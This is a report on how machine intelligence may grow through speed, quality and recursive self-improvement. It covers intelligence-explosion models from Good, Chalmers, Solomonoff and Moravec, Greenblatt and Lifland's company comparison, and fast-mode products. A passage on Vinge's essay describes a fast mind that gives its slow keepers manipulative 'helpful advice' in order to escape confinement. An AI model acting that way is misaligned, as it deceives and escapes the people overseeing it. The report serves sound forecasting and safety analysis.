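# Speed, quality and recursive self-improvement in the growth of machine intelligence

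## What speed, quality and recursive self-improvement mean

Machine intelligence is the ability of computer systems to do work that takes thought in a person, such as proving theorems, writing programs or planning an experiment. It can grow in speed, when a system thinks faster, or in quality, when it thinks better. A system's abilities may also go into improving the system itself or building its replacement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Forecasts of AI progress often treat these as the same thing, although a gain in one need not bring a gain in another. The distinction matters now because leading AI companies already use their own best models to help build the next ones, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report that followed an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

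### One theorem, four researchers

Consider a mathematician who, working alone, needs a year to prove a certain theorem.

If she thought ten times faster, she would have the same thoughts in the same order and finish in a little over five weeks. Only her thinking would speed up, so a colleague who takes a week to answer a letter would still take a week, which would feel like ten weeks to her.

Ten copies of her at ordinary speed do ten times as much thinking per day, but how much sooner they finish depends on how the proof divides. If it splits into ten independent lemmas, the copies also finish in about five weeks, plus whatever time they spend explaining their results to each other. If every lemma needs the one before it, only one copy can work at a time, and the proof still takes a year. If half of the work is a chain of this kind and the other half splits cleanly, ten copies need six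 months for the chain and about eighteen days for the rest.

A better mathematician who thinks at the same pace may finish in a month, because she tries the right substitution on the second day and skips the two hundred pages that lead nowhere. She may also prove theorems that the first mathematician would never prove, however long she worked.

The last researcher puts the theorem aside for three months to improve her own methods. She learns a neighbouring field and writes a program that checks her lemmas. If the new methods double her rate of progress, the theorem takes another six months and she finishes in nine. If they raise it by only a fifth, the theorem takes another ten months, and she would have finished sooner by starting at once. This is ordinary preparation. It becomes recursive when she uses the better methods to look for even better ones, and the first search improves the second.

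### The terms

*Speed* is the number of steps of thought that a system completes per unit of outside time. In a language model, the closest thing to a step is writing one token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Copies* are instances of a system that work in parallel. *Serial time* is the length of a chain of steps in which each step must wait for the one before. A system of speed s needs at least L/s units of time to complete a chain of L steps, so higher speed lowers this minimum but more copies do not.

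*Quality* is how good a system's answers are for a given number of steps, including which problems it can solve at all in practice. By this definition, a model that writes out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers uses more steps but does not gain quality. Researchers disagree about whether extra steps can substitute for quality, and counting them as quality would settle that dispute by definition.

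Unlike speed or the number of copies, quality has no natural unit. "Ten times smarter" has no agreed meaning, so forecasters who want to put quality into an equation have to use a proxy, such as a score on a set of tests.

All of these are properties that an engineer could measure in a system at a single moment. *Recursive self-improvement* is a process over time in which a system's abilities help to improve that system or its successor, and the improved abilities then help to make the next improvement. Each round may produce a faster system, a better one, or one so cheap to run that its owner can afford more copies.

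### Where the distinctions come from

The idea of machines that improve themselves is as old as the field of AI. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, points out that it was on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, and that half a century of attempts to build a system that keeps improving itself had failed. By then, the hope of building one was called the "bootstrap fallacy".

The classic argument for recursive self-improvement comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), he imagined a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

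The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in the steps. A machine more intelligent than humans is better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, that machine can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the next machine, and if each machine uses this ability, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

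The reasoning is sound, but it does not establish that there will be an explosion. A sequence can keep rising by smaller and smaller steps: 100, 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, never passing 120. An explosion requires a further premise about the size of the steps. Chalmers supplied one, the "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham (2026) quotes it in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey of the field's vocabulary. The thesis is an empirical claim, and people who doubt the explosion mostly doubt this premise. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, nine economists (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) object to Good's "unquestionably" because ideas may become harder to find, or some scarce input may limit the loop.

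Good's argument concerns quality and does not need a faster machine. Chalmers called the separate idea of runaway growth in processing speed the "speed explosion", and used "singularity" for the intelligence explosion, with or without a speed explosion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, moved attention from the first ultraintelligent machine to what might come before it. He coined the term "seed AI" for a system designed from the start for self-improvement. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent as the default scenario. His reasons for expecting AI to pass the human level quickly included self-improvement, the option of adding hardware, and the faster clock speed of transistors compared with neurons. He presented these reasons together, but a reader could accept any one without the others. In *Levels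 of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) argued that any degree of intelligence in an AI, however primitive, becomes a tool for building more. His self-improvement loop can therefore start far below the human level, which is a significant departure from Good, whose loop starts above it.

The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate has taken place, defines a seed AI more narrowly, as a general AI that rewrites its own source code without human intervention. This is a form of self-modification, in which a system changes its own code, weights or surrounding software. Self-modification is one route to recursive self-improvement, and another is for a system to help design a separate successor.

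In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the distinctions closest to the ones above. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the relevant chapter for an online reading group, describes his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It does best on tasks that break into parts, and improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, without necessarily being quicker or better at the things they can do. Bostrom compares this difference to the gap between humans and other animals, or between people with and without some particular cognitive ability.

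He added that the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at as it stands, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually bring about the others. A fast mind could use its extra time to design a better mind, and a better mind could design faster hardware. If that is right, the forms differ only in how long each would take to produce the others, but a delay of a century would lead to a very different future from a delay of a week.

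The reading-group summary also questions whether the collective form belongs on the list. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones, and collective intelligence looks more like a means to these improvements than a separate kind. A group has to spend time communicating and needs a task that can be divided, so a single mind with the same total speed should do at least as well. One person at ten times the speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. The summary suggests as a counterexample that groups combine different knowledge and approaches, but adds that one fast mind could try different approaches in turn. Copies still deserve a separate entry in forecasting, because an AI company with more chips can start another thousand instances of a model in an afternoon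 but cannot make one instance a thousand times faster.

### The parts of a present AI system

Good and Yudkowsky wrote about machines that nobody had built. Current systems have identifiable parts, and changing each part tends to affect something different.

The core of an AI system is its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds to input. A training program sets them by running data through the model and repeatedly adjusting the numbers, using specialised chips. After training, a separate program called the serving code runs the model for users. The scaffold is ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Toner and colleagues count work on nearly all of this as AI research and development: collecting data, devising algorithms and training procedures, designing and making hardware, and building tools for models to use.

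| Part | A typical change | What it usually moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | More arithmetic per second | Speed, or copies for the same money; larger training runs, and through them the quality of later models |
| Training code and data | A better learning algorithm, cleaner data | Quality of the next model, or the cost of reaching the same quality |
| Weights | Further training on hard problems | Quality |
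| Serving code | A quicker routine with the same outputs | Speed and copies; quality stays put |
| Scaffold | A proof checker, a file for notes | Quality of the system as a whole |

These tendencies have many exceptions. Engineers can gain speed by training a small model to imitate a large one, which changes the weights and usually lowers quality somewhat. A scaffold can use spare copies of a model to finish a job sooner by splitting the work among them. Operators can also trade some of these quantities against each other on the same hardware. A chip that handles many requests together completes more work in total, but each request takes longer.

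Most current models do not change their own weights as they work. An improvement to the training code therefore reaches users only when people at the company train a successor model. At the Georgetown workshop, an employee of a leading AI company described one way a model can contribute to its successor without changing its own code. He was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with scores attached) for training future models, far more than he could have made by himself.

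### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

The thousand environments count as recursive self-improvement under some definitions but not others. Two of the economists compared usages in a note for METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, and found that everyone means some feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk apply the term to any such feedback. Others keep it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Cunningham quotes Clark later using the term for both a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its successor on its own, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become more productive and the gains compound.

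Research papers add to the confusion with terms like "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve". *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that these terms conflate fundamentally different ambitions. The same label covers both a program that revises its answer before showing it to the user and one that conducts AI research.

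The loose sense is too broad, since almost any technology since the dawn of humanity has contributed to its own improvement, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Smiths, for example, used hammers to make better hammers. The strict sense combines autonomy with an expectation of speed, but either can occur without the other. A system might design its successors with no human help and take longer over each one, while a laboratory full of people might accelerate for years without ever handing over the whole job. The economists avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their technical work and separate ideas that others combine. "R&D automatability" means that AI can, on its own, make technological improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. "Self-sustaining acceleration" means that AI systems suffice to speed up progress in AI with no growth in outside inputs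 such as human labour or training hardware. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities become infinite in finite time.

In this report, recursive self-improvement means that a system's abilities help to improve it or its successor, and the improved system then helps with further improvement. People may take part, and the process may speed up, hold steady or die out. A model that revises one essay does not qualify, because nothing carries over to the next task. The thousand environments qualify if they make the next model better and that model helps to build another. This definition is easy to meet, and we can infer little about the future from the fact that a process meets it. It is harder to determine how strong the feedback is.

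### Four views

People disagree about whether more time to think produces better thinking. Some hold that speed is enough, because a mind of roughly human quality, run fast enough, would work out for itself whatever improvements it lacked. Others reply that quality is separate from speed, and cite the novelist Vernor Vinge's example of a dog's mind running at enormous speed, which would still be a dog's mind.

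Other writers focus less on how capable a system is than on how it affects the next one. For them, the main question about this feedback loop is whether each gain leads to further gains quickly enough to outrun the growing difficulty of finding them. Others argue that outside limits set the pace, because experiments take time, chips have to be manufactured, and even a brilliant researcher can do little without hardware to run experiments on. The two sides disagree about how much improvement a software feedback loop can deliver while the hardware and the human workforce stay the same size.

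## The view that faster thinking is enough

People who make the case for speed start with a human mind, which can already do research, and ask what would change if it ran faster. Some claim only that speed would transform research, whatever better thinking might add. Others claim that minds differ only in speed and memory, in which case better thinking would add nothing.

### A human mind on fast hardware

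Bostrom's example of a speed superintelligence, which Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, is a whole brain emulation. This is a computer model of one person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. At ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, the emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon (four years of unbroken thought divided by ten thousand is three and a half hours). At a million times, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day (eight hours times a million is a little over nine hundred years).

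To such a mind the outside world would seem almost to have stopped. If a friend dropped a teacup, Bostrom writes, an emulation at ten thousand times human speed could watch it fall for several hours, and meanwhile order a new cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. (A cup falls a metre in a little under half a second, which comes to about seventy-five minutes, so the nap would be short.)

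Hall arrived at similar numbers from the falling price of hardware. He expected that ten years after the first program with human-level ability, a machine of the same cost would run it a thousand times as fast as a person thinks. The program could then take a college course, including homework, in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. This speedup requires computing power per dollar to double every year, which is an optimistic version of Moore's law, the long-running tendency of chips to improve exponentially.

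Electronic hardware is fast enough to leave room for gains of this size. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's estimates that electronic components operate ten million times as fast as neurons, and that signals travel between them about two million times as fast as signals in the brain. A machine would not necessarily think ten million times faster, because it may need a great many operations to imitate what one neuron does.

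The emulation is a good example because it can be described without defining "smarter". If the original could write the thesis in four years, the copy can write it in an afternoon, provided the thesis needs only thought. A biologist's copy would still have to wait for cells to grow. But in this example somebody has already built a mind of human quality, so it gives no reason to expect that a fast but poor mind would reach that level.

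### Three companies

An AI company runs experiments as well as thinking about them, and a faster staff would not give it more chips to run them on. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate how much speed would help under that limit. They imagine three companies with the same total amount of computation for research.

| Company | Working time | Staff | Quality of staff |
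|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | One week | 800 | Nobody above today's median |
| NormalCorp | One year | 4,000 | The usual mixture |
| AutomatedCorp | Fifty years | 200,000 | All world-class |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future and has a year to work. SlowCorp has a week, a fifth of NormalCorp's staff and none of its best people. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match all the algorithmic progress SlowCorp makes in its week. Algorithmic progress means better methods that get more out of the same computation.

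AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 copies of an AI as good as the best human researcher, each working fifty times as fast as a person. That fifty includes a factor of three for working around the clock and a further gain from better coordination, so the thinking itself would be less than seventeen times as fast. Because the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp looks much like the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, Greenblatt infers that it should speed up progress at least as much, by a factor of ten or more. His best guess is about twenty.

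Someone who thinks that SlowCorp would be crippled but that AutomatedCorp would barely outpace NormalCorp has to explain why extra speed happens to stop helping at the level of human researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who think fifty times more slowly than people and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. If the aliens ran the same thought experiment, the step up to their own AutomatedCorp would be much like our step up from SlowCorp. We would think they were wrong to conclude that more speed would do little for them, and we may be making the same mistake.

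A person could also consistently believe that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp because chips matter far more than staff. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that anyone who believes this should expect little from AutomatedCorp.

#### Why speed counts for more than staff

AutomatedCorp has fifty times as much time and fifty times as many workers as NormalCorp, but the extra time helps more, because extra workers, like the mathematician's copies, lose time to coordination and repeated work. Economists often model this loss by assuming that when the staff grows N times, useful labour grows by N to the power λ, where λ is below 1. Greenblatt and Lifland's figures correspond to a λ of 0.7 for the step from 800 to 4,000 people and only 0.3 for the step from 4,000 to 200,000.

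- 5 to the power 0.7 is about 3.1.
- 50 to the power 0.3 is about 3.2.

Fifty times as many workers therefore provide only about 3.2 times as much labour, which makes the two steps nearly equal, as the comparison requires. Fifty times the speed provides fifty times as much labour, because researchers who think faster don't have to brief anyone new. To get the same gain from extra staff at an exponent of 0.3, NormalCorp would have to hire about 460,000 workers for each one it has, or nearly two billion people.

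The exponent of 0.3 is a deliberately severe assumption, but some people think science has scaled even worse. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader reported from his own unpublished counts that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. He blamed poor organisation. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, and a physicist described how experiments on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick) had gone from simple to "insanely hard" within a few years. If the physicist is right, the figures are not evidence that speeding up scientists works better than adding more of them, since faster scientists would run out of easy discoveries too.

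Speed and staff together give AutomatedCorp about 160 times NormalCorp's labour, before accounting for quality. Greenblatt guesses that progress would be twenty times faster, so he expects most of the extra labour to be wasted, presumably because the chips stay the same.

#### Where the comparison is uneven

Greenblatt and Lifland concede that the step down could hurt more than the step up helps, for several reasons. People need days to get going on anything, so a week is awkwardly short in a way that fifty years is not. They suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks to compensate. The changes in quality are also unequal, because SlowCorp loses its best researchers while AutomatedCorp only raises everyone else to the level of its best. If a handful of outstanding people produce most of the progress, AutomatedCorp gains less than SlowCorp loses.

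Another objection is that companies already try to balance spending on staff against spending on chips, so faster thinking without more chips may help little. Similarly, a wheat field with a hundredth of its water yields far less wheat, but a hundred times the water hardly helps. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much. The computation used in AI research has grown more than ten-millionfold since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and researchers have made progress throughout that range. Companies also cannot buy faster people, so they have not been able to balance human speed against chips.

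The second point is good, but the first is inconclusive because it shows only that researchers can use vastly more chips. AutomatedCorp has to use vastly more thought on the same chips, and no laboratory has tried that.

The comparison is also weaker evidence about speed alone than it seems, because AutomatedCorp gains speed, staff and quality all at once, though the authors attribute most of the gain to speed. If the gain did exceed twentyfold, Greenblatt thinks it would be hard to get less than three years' worth of overall AI progress in the first year.

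### Faster researchers who build faster computers

AutomatedCorp's researchers run at a fixed speed. If they worked on the computers that they themselves run on, each success would speed up the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) illustrates this with a simple model, which it credits to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that artificial researchers do all the work of improving computers, and that they take two years to double computer speed. They now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months:

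2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total time never passes four years. In this model, computer speed therefore becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year. But the tenth doubling would take only about thirty-four hours, and nobody could design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in that time. The model holds only while thinking is the slow part of the process.

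Solomonoff's own version is slower, and it is not quite about speed. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote c for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and set it to 1 at the start, when all its members are human. He wrote x for the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R for the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Two equations connect them:

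dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

According to the first, the community grows as fast as money can buy artificial members. The second makes computing power improve at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose A so that humans alone would double x every four years. When artificial researchers match the humans in number, c is 2 and the doubling time falls to two years. Combining the equations gives

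dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

and the square makes c reach infinity at a finite date. When R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has, and Solomonoff put the date 4.62 years away. With a tenth of the spending it was 11.11 years away, and with a hundredth, 21.51. A hundredfold cut in the budget therefore delays the outcome less than fivefold.

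Since c counts researchers, this model treats growth as adding copies. Cheaper computing buys more artificial scientists, and Solomonoff assumed that each one contributes fully, with no losses from coordination or duplicated work. In an afterword, he argued for an even larger gain from a single machine. With n times the processing capacity, it would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share everything in full detail, whereas human colleagues have to rely on talking. He offered no measurements, but if he was right, the same hardware does more as one large mind than as many small ones.

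He did not expect an actual infinity, and wrote that an infinite result usually means the equations no longer apply. He thought the weak point was the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling steadily. That fall had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered. He still thought the community would very likely grow a hundredfold within the eleven years. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, points out that the model starts only when machines come close to human intelligence, so it cannot be used to predict when that will happen.

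#### How little the speed has to grow

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) explored how far he could weaken the assumptions before growth no longer reached infinity in a finite time. He first assumed that every addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed, as when a better circuit and a better algorithm each double it. He rejected this as too optimistic, because new ideas often make old ones obsolete. He then made computing power proportional to knowledge, which gave ordinary exponential growth that never reaches infinity. Growth reached infinity in a finite time again when he made computing power proportional to the square of knowledge.

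We can see why by treating each equal addition to knowledge as one generation of computers, with the first generation taking two years. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the total time is 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. If it is n² times as fast, the total is 2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 3.3 years. Increasing speed by equal amounts is therefore not enough to keep the total time finite, but speed does not have to double each generation.

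Moravec got his squared term by assuming that both the power of each computer and the number of computers grow in proportion to knowledge. In his model, faster computers alone gave exponential growth, and he needed the number of computers to grow as well for knowledge to reach infinity in a finite time.

Moravec's later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), shows that a quantity reaches infinity in finite time if it grows at a rate equal to itself raised to any power above 1, so a square is more than enough. With a power of 2 this happens at time 1, with 1.1 at time 10 and with 1.01 at time 100. That makes Solomonoff's result surprisingly robust. If we put Greenblatt and Lifland's exponent of 0.3 into Solomonoff's second equation, so that extra researchers count for far less, the square becomes a power of 1.3. At the highest rate of spending, the equation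 then reaches infinity after about seventeen years, compared with less than five in Solomonoff's version.

This mathematics assumes that only thinking takes time and that progress does not become much harder along the way. The researchers at the end of Solomonoff's series are also no better than those at the start. For speed to be enough in the fullest sense, a mind of fixed quality would have to be able to reach, given time, whatever a better mind could reach.

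### Whether minds differ in anything else

One argument that faster thinking could be enough comes from the theory of computation. In the 1930s Alan Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any computation any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and plenty of paper can follow the same steps. If thinking is a kind of computation, a person could carry out every thought of a superior mind, though very slowly, and the two would differ only in speed and memory.

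The physicist David Deutsch is the best-known defender of human universality, though his claim is not quite that faster thinking is enough. According to *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a critique, Deutsch holds that all humans are "universal explainers", able in principle to grasp any computable idea, much as any general-purpose computer can run any program. On this account, people differ in the knowledge they have acquired, not in intelligence. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*, Deutsch expects AI to arrive by a "jump to universality" from something much less powerful. He writes that a chatbot can get better at imitating humans without getting any closer to being able to think.

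By David Deutsch's account, speed does nothing for a system that has not made the jump to general intelligence. In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview with the Dutch research organisation TNO, he calls the AI of that time almost the opposite of artificial general intelligence. He gives the example of a chess computer, which considers billions of possibilities while a human player considers a few hundred. Deutsch thinks the human is doing something completely different and can explain the moves.

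The obvious reply to the argument from Turing is that someone can carry out a program without understanding it. A clerk who has never played chess could work through a grandmaster-level program line by line and move the right piece, with no idea why it was right. At one step per second, he would need more than thirty years to do what an ordinary computer does in one second, but he would not learn chess however long he worked. One participant in the discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* similarly objects that Turing's kind of universality misses important qualities of understanding.

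The clerk also needs somebody to give him the program. A mind that lacks a good method has to find one, and speed helps only if the mind has some idea where to look. Trying every possible program in turn would take too long, since the number of candidates doubles with each added bit. When we say that one mathematician is better than another, we mostly mean that she comes up with good methods sooner, and the theory of computation does not cover that ability.

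alanf, a LessWrong contributor who defends Deutsch, answers that the critics have attacked the wrong claim. Deutsch writes of "levels of universality" between AI and a universal explainer, which would make no sense if being able to run any program were already enough. alanf agrees that people cannot simulate what they do not yet understand. But if they one day learn how to write an artificial general intelligence, he argues, memory and processor speed will no longer limit what they can understand. Any remaining limit would have to come from somewhere else, and he asks where.

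This answer deals with the clerk, but it makes universality mean the ability to create explanations, and Turing's theorem does not show that humans have that ability without limit. Deutsch has to argue for that separately. His critics on LessWrong suggest that the limit alanf asks about could come from the brain's wiring, such as inborn structures of language or perception that nobody can erase and replace. Hall offers the best evidence against them. People cannot picture a four-dimensional object, but they have found ways to represent one and predict its properties, and doing so gets easier with practice.

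An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast asked Deutsch whether adults with very low literacy could explain quantum computing. The interviewer cited an American survey in which more than a fifth of adults fell into the lowest level, where people cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that some people have brain damage so severe that they cannot do things an ape can do. He said that, at some point, installing the program for reading the licence would require augmenting their "hardware and software". This answer is consistent with the principle, but it also means that more time would not be enough for some people.

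Hall considered universality more generally, asking whether there is a level of ability at which a mind can keep improving itself without limit. He noted two points against it: chimpanzees will never build an AI of even chimpanzee level, however long they work, and no known animal, including humans, has shown runaway self-improvement. He found science the most impressive evidence in its favour. Individual scientists forget things and die, but the scientific community has no obvious limit on what it can learn. If engineers can build a machine of human intelligence, they can build one that does the work of the whole community.

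That is probably the best argument for speed, since a fast enough machine could do the work of every scientist in turn. But the scientific community includes people like Newton and Einstein, and Hall thought such people saw things that others could not have seen "no matter how long they took". He suspected that the average human mind falls just short of universality, and estimated that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140. So he wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would take off.

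## The view that quality is separate: why a faster mind is not a smarter one

People who think quality is separate from speed support Hall's suspicion about a sped-up average mind with an argument that applies to any mind that works in steps.

### The same thoughts, sooner

Suppose a mind passes through a series of states, where a state includes everything it is thinking and remembering at that moment. The next state depends only on the present one and on whatever comes in through the senses:

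next state = F(present state, input)

F stands for the way the mind is built. Now run every part of the mind ten times as fast, and give it the same inputs at the same steps. It starts in the same state and F has not changed, so its second state is the same as before, and so are its third and all the later ones. If the original reached a wrong answer at step 5,000, the fast version reaches the same wrong answer at step 5,000, in a tenth of the time. (If some of its choices are random, individual runs will differ, but the odds of each answer stay the same.)

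The argument requires every part to speed up equally. If an engineer speeds up a mind's reasoning but not its memory, things may happen in a different order, and the mind may have different thoughts.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter applied this reasoning to a whole simulated world. If better hardware speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings at the same rate, the inhabitants cannot tell. Only those who could see outside would notice a difference, because people there would seem slower, "but not dumber".

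Speed does affect how soon a mind finishes a task and how much it can do before a deadline. If a chess program that has three minutes for each move runs ten times as fast, it can play the same move after eighteen seconds. It can also use the full three minutes to take ten times as many steps, and perhaps find a better move. The slow program would have found that move too if it had been given thirty minutes. The improvement comes from the extra steps, and speed only lets the program complete them before the deadline. How much extra steps help depends on the mind and the task, so researchers have to measure it.

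Information from the outside world also doesn't arrive any faster just because a mind thinks faster. A detective who thinks ten times as fast has ten times as long to consider each clue, but she doesn't get any more clues. Hutter expects such a mind to make better decisions because it can reflect more, though he suspects there may be a limit to what it can do with limited information. If the surroundings speed up instead, the mind gets more information for each decision and less time to think about it.

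Chalmers explicitly assumes that a gain in speed with no other relevant change does not count as a gain in intelligence. He shows that if each machine in Solomonoff's four-year series is twice as fast as the last and also 10 per cent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within the four years. If only intelligence rose, each generation would take two years, so there would be time for just two, and the second would be 21 per cent more intelligent than the original.

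### Speed for sale

AI companies now sell speed as a separate product. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Fast mode*, customers can pay extra to have Claude Opus 5.5 write up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second. The model is the same, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities". The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that Anthropic charged up to six times the standard price when it launched the mode for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *Fast mode* also offers up to 2.5 times the speed, and costs twice the standard rate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

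Anthropic's fast mode shortens the time Claude takes per token, and a separate setting, called effort, changes how many tokens Claude uses in a response. A customer who turns on fast mode and lowers the effort enough to halve the tokens can get an answer up to five times sooner, but only the lower effort can make the answer worse.

Anthropic's *Fast mode* page for users of its programming tool, Claude Code, recommends the mode for live debugging and urgent deadlines, and standard speed for long tasks that the model carries out alone. This would be odd advice if speed made the model more capable, since long tasks often need the most capability.

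OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service, introduced in August 2026, that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to fourteen times its standard speed, or 750 tokens per second. Until then, customers who wanted answers in real time usually had to choose a smaller or more specialised model, which often meant lower quality. Cerebras (2026) reports that it changed only the hardware and kept the same weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings. The fast version completed a sample of legal, financial and engineering tasks, matched for quality, 5.6 times as fast as the standard one. On matched questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic knowledge, it was 6.9 times as fast.

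These companies all sell the products they describe, so their claims about quality are weaker evidence than an independent test. But the engineering is consistent with the argument, because the same weights and settings should give answers of the same quality on any chip that does the arithmetic correctly.

If the model wrote fourteen times as fast throughout but finished the tasks only 5.6 times as fast, then about 12 per cent of the original time must have gone on something else, such as waiting for other software. Even an infinitely fast model would therefore have finished those tasks only about nine times as fast.

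### Vinge's fast dog

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the best-known version of this view in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He imagines you locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, he argues, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Vinge calls a mind with this advantage in speed weakly superhuman. He thought it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which is plausible because three weeks would feel to it like more than 57,000 years.

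Strong superhumanity would be more than a human-equivalent mind with a faster clock. Vinge found it hard to say what it would be like, so he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to ..." At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in under nine hours. Vinge allowed that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence described the weak kind, which is only faster, and that the strong kind was the better guide to what would follow.

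Four years later, in a message to an internet mailing list titled *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked whether speeding up a human brain enough would make it a superintelligence, and whether the same was true of a dog's brain. In a reply titled *Re: Genius dogs*, Anders Sandberg (1997) separated "qualitative" intelligence, the ability to find good solutions, from "quantitative" intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given period. He wrote that speeding up a mind increases only the second, so an uploaded dog remains a dog even if it lives for millennia. In another reply under that title, Hal Finney (1997) made the same claim about average people and general relativity. As a test, he suggested giving an average person hard puzzles from Mensa, the high-IQ society, and unlimited time to solve them.

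Finney's test would be a start, but choosing from five possible answers to a puzzle is very different from developing general relativity without a list of options.

The same-states argument shows that a fast dog has the thoughts an ordinary dog would have over a thousand years. But no ordinary dog has lived that long, and one that did might learn something, so the argument does not settle what a fast dog could come to understand. Vinge also has to show that some insights are beyond a dog however many steps its mind takes, and for that we have to look at real minds.

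Other animals provide some evidence that quality is separate from speed. Humans do not think faster than dogs, as Hutter points out, and dogs differ from worms in more than speed. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom attributes the dominance of our species to capabilities that other animals' brains lack. One objection is that humans owe their success to cooperation and to knowledge passed down over generations, and that a human alone might be less impressive. Bostrom answers that even isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have remarkable skills. This partly answers the objection, though a small band still inherits what its ancestors learned.

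Bostrom's comparison between people with and without a certain ability isolates that ability better than the comparison with animals, because the two people are alike in nearly every other way. For example, some people with normal hearing and intelligence cannot recognise a familiar tune, and playing it again doesn't help. A determined person could still learn musical notation, write down the notes with the help of a tuner, and look them up in a catalogue. General reasoning would then do in an hour what the ability does in seconds. The example shows that minds differ in more than overall speed, but it also suggests that lacking an ability sometimes only makes a task slower.

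### What a thousandfold speed-up adds

For some problems, we can calculate how much a mind gains from extra speed if it keeps the same method. Suppose a door is controlled by a row of n switches, each either up or down. Only one arrangement opens the door, and nothing happens until all the switches are right. There are 2^n arrangements, so each extra switch doubles the number to try.

A machine that tries a billion arrangements per second can get through every arrangement of 46 switches in a day. A machine a thousand times as fast can manage 56 switches, because ten more switches multiply the number of arrangements by 1,024, and one a million times as fast can manage 66. With a hundred switches, even the millionfold machine could need about 40 million years.

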